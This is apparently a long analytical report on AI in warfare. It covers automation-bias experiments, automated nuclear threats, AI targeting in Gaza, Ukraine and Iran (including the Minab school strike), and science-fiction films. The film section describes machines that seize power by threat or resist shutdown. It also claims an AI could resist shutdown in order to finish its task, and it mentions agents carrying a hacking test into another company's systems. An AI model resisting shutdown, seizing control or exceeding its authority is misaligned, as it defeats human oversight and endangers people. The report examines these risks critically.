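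3. In each of ten real rounds, the respondent has seven or ten seconds to label a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy.
4. A "team member" then offers its own identification. The respondent learns whether this adviser is an algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it has had "extensive testing and training" or is still being tested.
5. The respondent keeps the first answer or changes it.

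In a few rounds, no advice arrived and the first answer stood. In the rest, the researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. The table shows what a disagreement can reveal when the aircraft is in fact friendly.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | Enemy | Enemy | Automation bias, if the adviser is an algorithm |
| Friendly | Enemy | Friendly | Correct rejection |
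| Enemy | Friendly | Friendly | Correct use |
| Enemy | Friendly | Enemy | Algorithm aversion, if the adviser is an algorithm |

In the five easier rounds, respondents could check the advice by comparing the picture with the guide. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so following the advice could be a reasonable guess even when the advice was wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people changed their answers, and participants did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, a peak of 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

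Other influences were small. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points, and a harder picture raised it by 3.5. Each extra correct answer during practice lowered it by about one point, presumably because people who did well trusted themselves more.

The curve shows who relies on advice, but not who relies on it too much, because about half the advice was right. Its expert end is based on very few people, since only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. There is some evidence that knowledge improves people's judgment as well as changing how often they defer. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of switched answers that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

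### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers only the easier rounds in which the adviser was an algorithm.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed to follow wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
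| The same, as a predicted share of rounds in which the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row is the most useful because it covers wrong advice, the only kind that can mislead anyone. Its estimate adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets were about 10 points less likely to follow wrong advice, although with a sample this size the true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 18 points.

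Kahn and colleagues take the third row to mean that cadets were as averse to algorithms as civilians, and that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups. Neither conclusion seems safe. If the advice was right in about half the rounds, a figure of 45% would mean that people refused nearly nine out of every ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes everyone who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

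There is better evidence that cadets are less prone to automation bias, but it is unclear why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped. But in the adjusted comparison, neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted whether they would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it three years later.

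Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a "high-confidence" adviser and 4.6% with a "low-confidence" one, while civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate with both. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, and in a real headquarters it might be. But in the experiment the researchers set the advice at random for both kinds of adviser, so the description was unrelated to accuracy. An officer who trusts a system because it is certified is protected only to the extent that the certification is honest and up to date.

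The 8.3% comes from cadets who had not yet served as officers, and it may not match the error rate of officers in combat. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered for the survey, which took about 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit. Nobody was tired or under fire, no enemy was trying to make the algorithm fail, and no one's life depended on answering within the few seconds allowed for each picture. The test also left out errors of omission, where a person misses something because the machine gave no alert.

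Every respondent committed to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer using a target recommender usually sees the recommendation first and may never form a separate view, so the experiment could easily understate the problem. For decisions that aren't urgent, a simple precaution could be to have the officer record a judgment before the software displays its recommendation.

### When the evidence is no longer on the screen

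People gave way much more often in an experiment where they couldn't check the evidence. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of eight images, each marked for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed with them at random.

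When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Those who reversed were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have deferred to the robot without being convinced.

Calling this overtrust is slightly unfair to the participants. Someone who is right 72% of the time, and assumes that an independent adviser is equally good, has no reason to prefer either answer when the two disagree, so reversing about half the time would be reasonable. Their main problem was that they didn't know how reliable the robot was and couldn't find out. An officer who receives a recommendation without the images behind it is in a similar position, although Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of military targeting.

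### Why a more accurate machine can get less scrutiny

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is probably because checking takes effort and is rewarded only when it finds a mistake. An operator who has checked 500 recommendations and found nothing wrong would tend to see further checking as a waste of time.

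Better software can still be safer, even if its operator checks it less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system gets 200 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and its wary operator catches 90% of the mistakes, so 20 get through. A better system gets ten of 1,000 wrong and its trusting operator catches 20% of them, so eight get through. The second arrangement is safer, but almost entirely because of the software, since the operator catches only two mistakes. If the enemy then finds a decoy that makes the better system get 200 wrong, and the operator still catches only 20%, 160 get through.

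Professional experience only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the mammograms themselves, so access to the evidence isn't enough when it is difficult to interpret. Because all of them saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the result.

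The effects of workload and fatigue are less clear. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are near the end of a shift. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased these oversights. It also reported that correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing mistakes, a kind of benefit that a military force would lose if it removed advisory software altogether.

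Remedies have a mixed record as well. The prescribing study concluded that the interventions researchers had tried, including encouraging people to verify the advice, had achieved little. But *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites earlier research in which people who encountered system errors during training checked the system more often afterwards. This suggests that armed forces could run exercises in which instructors plant wrong recommendations, and repeat them often enough that the habit of checking doesn't fade.

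### Threats that a machine would carry out

Machines can also influence people as part of an enemy's threat. The theory that automatic retaliation deters attack assumes that the people threatened will believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this assumption in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) with a more aggressive use of automation, in which the invading state makes the threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions.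 They ran the experiment three times in Britain, and the table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Respondents | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Expected risk of a mistaken launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
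| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant change | 9 points lower | No significant change |

The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second left this out, which made the two versions more alike. In the first survey, the share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%, though more than 40% of respondents still supported using force.

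The politicians were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less certain of their estimate in the computer version, or that they thought automation would give them a better excuse for retreating. Both explanations are plausible, but with 117 respondents the result could also be partly chance. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article about the experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

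Even if automation does make threats more credible, it can make nuclear war more likely. The extra credibility comes from removing the leader's chance to stop. In simplified form:

*Risk of nuclear use = q × c + (1 − q) × a*

*q* is the chance that the other side defies the threat, *c* the chance that the weapons are then launched, and *a* the chance of a mistaken launch without any defiance. Suppose that with a human in control *q* is 45%, *c* is 40% and *a* is close to zero, which gives a risk of 18%. Suppose also that automation lowers *q* by nine points, as in the survey of politicians, but doubles *c* to 80% and raises *a* to 2%. The risk is then about 30%. These numbers are only illustrative, but in general, if a threat becomes twice as likely to be carried out, the chance of defiance has to fall by more than half for the risk to fall, even without counting accidents. The effects in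 these surveys were much smaller than that.

Respondents in the experiment knew that the system was switched on, but in a real crisis a government would struggle to prove this, since it would be unlikely to show its enemy the code. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states might therefore bluff, hoping to gain the advantage without the risk. If bluffing became common, a genuine system would be more dangerous, because the other side might assume that it was a bluff too. In the example, if automation doubled *c* but left *q* at 45%, the risk would rise to 37%. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves advise NATO countries against automating nuclear launch.

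### What a rule requiring human approval would achieve

For ordinary targeting, a rule that requires only a person's approval would achieve very little reliably. The cadets, the radiologists and the people listening to the robot all made the final decision, so they would all have satisfied the rule. Yet some resisted most of the machine's mistakes and others gave way to most of them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to "meaningfully control" an AI system, even though the user is formally in charge.

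The standard of meaningful human control also requires understanding and time. These experiments suggest that officers also need the underlying evidence, the skill to interpret it, and the system's recent error rate in similar conditions. Holding them responsible would then be fairer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* suggests that operators who follow a machine without consulting readily accessible evidence against it are plausibly negligent.

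Instructors could also use exercises with planted mistakes to measure how well human approval catches errors, by counting how many of the mistakes staff reject. They would need to include correct recommendations too, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A regulator could then require a minimum score before a unit used the system in combat. Staff may be more alert in an exercise than in combat, but the test would still reveal much more than a log of approvals.

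Even a bare approval rule is important for nuclear launch, because it would prohibit the automated threat in the Estonian scenario and give somebody the chance to refuse. A single refusal might be enough to prevent a launch. But it is unclear whether anyone would refuse, particularly if their only evidence was the machine's own assessment.

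## AI targeting and drones in recent wars

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, officers in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran have taken machine advice in real wars, where lives were at stake. Most public information about how they used it comes from military statements that outsiders can't check and journalists' anonymous sources, and the two often conflict. Where neither settles a point, analysts have to guess at the software's role from the pace of the strikes and what they hit.

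### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used two decision-support systems, neither of which fires weapons, in the war that began in October 2023. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender flagged people as suspected militants.

The best-known account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the names were wrong, and early in the war it accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each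 junior militant.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, and some strikes killed people who were never on it, so 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this dispute may be about wording, since software that cross-references intelligence on a person can easily produce a score. The more important disagreement is about whether analysts did examine each target independently.

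Later reporting has weakened the claim that operators had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, consider the claim likely to be incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. But review times may have varied between units and from month to month, so an officer who reported taking 20 seconds and one who reported taking far longer could both be telling the truth. Outsiders can't tell which was typical without the system's logs.

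If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders' choices matter more and the software less. Somebody has to set the cut-off score above which a person becomes a target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut-off of 90 yields 5,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and a cut-off of 70 yields 30,000, 20% of them wrong. Lowering the cut-off would raise the number of people wrongly marked from 250 to 6,000 without any change to the software. People also decided how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill. Stricter rules would have reduced civilian deaths even with the same software, though an army following the existing rules could still have killed a great many civilians without it.

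Software affects how many targets a force has to choose from. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system produced 100 a day. Kochavi was proud of the system and may not be a neutral source, but his figures suggest why review of each target could become less thorough. With the new system, the army no longer had to stop or slow down for lack of targets.

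### Ukraine's drones in the last stretch

Ukraine uses software to manage battlefield data on a large scale. Besides Delta, Kahn and colleagues name GisArta and Kropyva as systems that combine sensor data and recommend how to act on it. Jamming has also pushed both sides to automate the last part of a drone attack, which is a more novel development.

In a typical guided attack, a pilot flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the vehicle by comparing each video frame with the previous one, and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link near the ground, the drone continues its attack. Under the Pentagon's definition, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target.

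Once the tracker takes over, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if a civilian steps into view during the 18 seconds a drone takes to cover the last 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. The tracker may also switch to a similar vehicle nearby. These risks are real, but a gunner can't recall a shell after firing it either.

The military benefit seems to be large. In a 2025 paper for CSIS, Bondar estimated that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. Such estimates are rough, because hit rates vary with the jamming, the pilot and the target, and developers have an interest in high figures. But even half that improvement would explain why the technology has spread.

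Far fewer drones choose their own targets. Nobody has published a reliable count, and the best guide is still Bondar and Mande's more cautious statement that no one has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. Combat video doesn't show whether a drone chose its target, because a drone that found a tank by itself looks the same as it dives as one whose pilot marked the tank ten seconds earlier. Manufacturers may call either kind "autonomous", or may use the word for a drone that merely navigates without satellites.

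So far, the war supports only part of the argument from competition. Drones that depend on a constant link do badly, and both sides have responded with automation, but they have mostly automated steering and left the choice of target to people. Automating that choice would be a small technical step, since a drone that already has a camera and recognition software could be programmed to search for a vehicle once its link fails. Whether armies take that step will depend partly on how often the software mistakes their own vehicles for the enemy's.

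### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, called this nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He said the operation had used the Maven Smart System across the whole battle space.

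To see where Maven could save time, it helps to know how American staff choose targets before a war. Defense One (2026) describes six stages:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A specialist matches the targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
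5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for units.

According to press accounts, Maven has been used in at least three of these stages. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that Maven recommends weapons based on stocks and past results, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If the claim about legal assessment is accurate, software has begun to do part of the work that, under the legal argument for restriction, should be left to people. It is not publicly known how much the lawyers relied on it.

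Officials describe a more modest role for AI. A Central Command spokesperson said that it helps screen incoming data, which frees analysts for verification, according to a report reprinted in Jewish World Review. Cooper said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, though DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the systems in use. These statements are compatible with the press accounts, because software can rank a thousand targets while a person formally approves each one.

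The claims about speed are harder to compare. Cooper said that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, people familiar with the Pentagon's later review described a smaller gain for one task, saying that preparing target lists had gone from hours to minutes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an older claim from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps that a team of 20 using Maven did what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Kahn and colleagues report the same comparison and add that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 is also 100 times 20, this may be the staffing comparison restated as time.

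The comparison with 2003 is impressive, but it measures output per person, not how many targets were correct. An exercise also lacks an enemy who moves, hides and destroys sensors. The 2003 team used older computers and communications, so some of the gain would have come without AI.

The figures show that the United States attacked very quickly while using Maven heavily, but not how long anyone spent on each decision. Although a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, many teams work at once, and staff had prepared the first day's list before the war. The number of available missiles and aircraft also limits the pace. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that speed appeals to militaries because continuous strikes stop an enemy from rebuilding what it has lost.

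### How the military used Claude

Claude matters here because it is a frontier model, whereas much of Maven is narrower software. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios. This use came hours after President Trump, in a contract dispute, had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, links Claude to Maven and the 1,000 targets of the campaign's first day.

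These accounts are detailed, but they rely on the newspapers' unnamed sources. George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) counts two unnamed sources for the use of Claude against Iran, and notes that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it used the model. "Target identification" could mean that Claude pulled the name of a base out of an intercepted message, which is close to translation. It could also mean that Claude proposed the base as a target and gave reasons, and so helped choose what to destroy.

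A frontier model seems to have been part of the software that staff used to plan attacks. There is no public evidence that it selected a target without human approval or went beyond its authority. It is also unknown whether its advice was good, and the simulated crises suggest that such advice can depend heavily on wording. A ban on frontier models in targeting would have to remove a tool that planners already rely on, and Olson writes that replacing Claude would take months.

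### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren. Bloomberg later counted at least 123 children killed. Zee News reports that the Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

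Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. So the missiles apparently hit what American forces had aimed at, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

Most of what is known about that choice comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it. The school stood on land that an IRGC naval unit had once occupied. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site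 as an IRGC facility. Staff loaded the site into Maven with the other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Officials said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut its specialists in preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, though the rules didn't require them to.

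The accounts are not fully consistent. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school, but an image of that age would date from about 2019, after the football pitch appeared. A UN fact-finding mission gave a different reason for the strike, concluding that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true if the tip concerned a building the database already listed as military. But if the tip prompted the strike, Maven's ranking of the site mattered less.

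The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. It held that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The Pentagon's own investigation began in March and was nearly complete by mid-October, but officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

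The findings on whether AI contributed to the strike are credible but unpublished. If Bloomberg's sources describe the investigation accurately, Pentagon investigators concluded that over-reliance on AI was one of several contributing factors. That is much weaker than the headline claim that an AI "kill chain" was behind the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. It is also not publicly known whether Claude, as opposed to other software in Maven, had any part in the strike.

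The same mistake could have happened without AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked out the wrong building, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. No language model or target recommender was involved. Staff working by hand from the Minab database would also have found an IRGC facility listed there.

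AI could still have made the mistake more likely. It may have let staff compile a longer list than they had time to check, or reassured them so that each person assumed the software had done the checking. The second explanation fits the officials' account and the experiments on automation bias. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Investigators could test both explanations by checking logs for who opened the site's file, for how long, and which images they looked at.

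The haste was also a choice. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, pointed out that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from rushing under attack, especially in an operation launched by choice. The school was also a fixed target, and the argument from competition is weakest for such targets.

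Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson and want more AI. According to NDTV, they suggest automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and someone familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found anomalies. Such checks seem worth adding, and a simple comparison with a public map might well have saved the school. But some staff had already trusted a check that didn't exist, and they might rely even more heavily on a real one.

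The strike also complicates Sparrow's argument about responsibility. He feared that nobody would be to blame when a machine chose the target, but several people could be blamed for Minab: whoever left the database uncorrected, the staff who trusted Maven, the leaders who cut the review teams and set the deadline, and the commander who approved the list. Each can blame another, and Palantir can cite its contract. A court or an inquiry could still determine who was responsible, but only with the records that the Pentagon has not released.

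### What secrecy hides

Investigators could identify the missile at Minab from its fragments, but they couldn't tell from the rubble what the software had contributed. More generally, outsiders learn about some of the worst strikes, but not how many recommendations staff received, how many they rejected, or how many were wrong. They can't calculate an error rate from one known disaster among 13,000 targets. If staff had misidentified one target in 1,000, they would have made 13 such mistakes, and some of those strikes might have hit empty buildings and gone unreported.

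Even complete figures could be misread, because an armed force's error rate can fall while its number of mistaken strikes rises. Suppose a force hit the wrong building in 20 of 1,000 strikes before it adopted a target recommender, and in 50 of 5,000 afterwards. The developer could truthfully call the software more accurate, since the error rate fell from 2% to 1%. But the force would have hit more than twice as many wrong buildings, because it attacked five times as often. Whether the software made the war worse would depend on whether the extra strikes would have happened anyway, and whether they shortened the war.

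Civilian deaths are a poor measure of what AI does because they depend on the number of strikes, the size of the bombs, where the enemy is, and how many deaths commanders will accept. A fair comparison would need similar targets, chosen with and without AI under the same rules. Only armed forces could make that comparison, using their own records.

### Which of the predicted harms have appeared

| Predicted harm | Evidence from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran |
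| --- | --- |
| A faster pace of attacks | Strong. Israeli and American officials boast of it, though software is only one cause |
| Thin human review | Moderate. Officers and officials describe it in Gaza and Iran, but nobody has published measured review times |
| Blame that is hard to assign | Moderate. No one has publicly answered for Minab |
| Weapons that choose the wrong target on their own | No well-documented case |
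| A frontier model that exceeds its authority in combat | No public case |
| A flash war between automated forces | None |
| Escalation between nuclear powers because of AI | None that anyone has traced to AI |

The best-documented harms come from software that recommends targets, which most proposed bans on autonomous weapons would not cover. These harms also fit the pessimistic theory that armed forces use the time software saves to attack sooner instead of checking targets more carefully. In the officials' account of the Minab strike, leaders did this, and staff had less time to check despite having faster tools. One strike can't establish how the rest of the campaign went, and analysts elsewhere may have used the extra time well.

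The empty rows are weaker evidence than they look. Automated systems can't trigger each other unless both sides have them, and neither Hamas nor Iran had anything comparable to its enemy's systems. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, but people still choose most of their drones' targets. None of these wars has involved direct combat between two nuclear powers, so the theory of a flash war between them remains untested. If a model exceeded its authority inside a classified network, the public might never find out.

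## Films about machine weapons and their use in politics

The films people cite when discussing military AI are mostly about nuclear weapons. They hardly show the best-documented harm from AI in recent wars, which is a hurried officer approving a bad recommendation. Generals, campaigners and their critics have all used these films in argument, and one film seems to have led to a presidential directive. This section starts with the plots because people often remember the robots and forget how the war began.

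### What goes wrong in each story

In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union on his own authority. The Soviets have built a device that will make the whole planet uninhabitable after any nuclear attack. Nobody can switch it off, and the Soviets haven't yet told anyone it exists. One damaged bomber never receives the order to turn back, and the device goes off. The device has no intelligence and works as its builders intended. The film implies that no government should make retaliation automatic and irrevocable. Researchers still defend that rule. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a less extreme system that it also kept secret.

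In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody, including its designer, can get back in. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until it is restored. Colossus ends up ruling the world by threat, on the grounds that its designers told it to prevent war. This is an extreme case of misalignment. Researchers disagree about how likely such a machine is, but the film's implied rule, that nobody should hand over weapons they can't take back, doesn't depend on the likelihood.

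At the start of *WarGames* (1983), about a fifth of missile crews fail to launch in a surprise test, so officials replace them with a computer. A teenager looking for unreleased games dials into it and starts "Global Thermonuclear War". NORAD's screens show the simulated Soviet attack as real, and the commanding general comes close to retaliating. He waits, and the bases that were supposedly destroyed answer his calls. The computer still tries to launch missiles to finish the game. The film supports keeping people in the launch sequence and keeping simulations away from live systems. It fits the historical record better than the other films do. Simulated data had reached NORAD's live screens in November 1979, and OpenAI's agents carried a hacking test into another company's systems in 2026.

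*The Terminator* (1984) explains only briefly how its war began, and the 1991 sequel gives more detail. Bombers with a new onboard computer fly without crews and have a perfect record, so the government builds a network called Skynet and removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It launches missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian response to kill its enemies at home. Some serious thinkers consider most of these steps plausible. A good record does tend to reduce scrutiny, and a machine could resist being switched off without self-awareness or hatred, simply because it can't finish a task once it is off. Whether such a machine would try to exterminate people is disputed. The films imply that advanced systems should stay out of nuclear command and that operators must always be able to shut them down.

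Campaigners made *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of less than eight minutes, to support a treaty. According to The Independent, it shows swarms of drones that carry explosives and use facial recognition, voting records and social media data to find their victims. The drones obey perfectly, but they are cheap and almost anyone can give the orders. The film implicitly argues for a ban on such weapons, and researchers have argued publicly about whether the threat is realistic.

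The table applies three of the restrictions that people propose for real systems to the five stories.

| Story | Ban on weapons without human control | Ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions | No frontier models in targeting or command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Dr. Strangelove* | No help | Helps only if it covers simple automatic triggers | No help |
| *Colossus* | No help | Prevents the disaster | Prevents the disaster |
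| *WarGames* | No help | Stops the computer's launch, but not the false alarm | Probably keeps the computer out |
| *The Terminator* and its sequel | Stops the robots, but not the nuclear war | Prevents the disaster | Prevents the disaster |
| *Slaughterbots* | Helps if it keeps the drones out of killers' hands | No help | No help |

News reports about a ban on killer robots often carry a picture of a Terminator, but Skynet's main attack in the films uses nuclear missiles, which a treaty on conventional weapons would not cover. In Terminator 2, the engineer whose work leads to Skynet helps destroy that work, much as a supplier might refuse to provide a system. The military builds Skynet anyway in the third film (2003), which illustrates the usual objection to relying on suppliers to refuse, that the military can get the system without them.

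James Cameron, who directed the first two Terminator films, told Rolling Stone in August 2025 that he still saw a danger of a Terminator-style apocalypse if states combined AI with weapons, including nuclear forces. He worried that events would move too fast for people to follow. He hoped that states would keep a human in the loop, but added that human mistakes had already brought the world close to nuclear war. His concern is much closer to strategists' warnings about shrinking decision time than to the films' killer robots. Cameron's fame draws attention to the argument but isn't evidence for it, and his warning has had no documented effect on policy.

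### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

The best-documented case of one of these films influencing policy is Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames*. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, recounts that the film opened on 3 June 1983 and that Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. On 8 June he interrupted a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen to ask whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he described the plot, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think", as New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the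 Reagan Administration* relates.

In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first White House policy on hacking. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the directive's call for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's communications and computers.

The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* overstates the film's role by crediting it with most of the government's awakening to the problem. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, Vessey found people inside the National Security Agency (NSA) who had been warning about it for some time. FindLaw adds that a small group of scientists had worried about it since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and that American intelligence was already exploiting similar holes in Russia and China. People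 in the government knew of the problem, but it did not have the president's attention. Fifteen months passed between Reagan's question and the directive, so other causes may have contributed. Most retellings also rely on a single book, Kaplan's *Dark Territory*. Still, the sequence of film, question, answer and directive is unusually clear, and the film probably hastened the directive.

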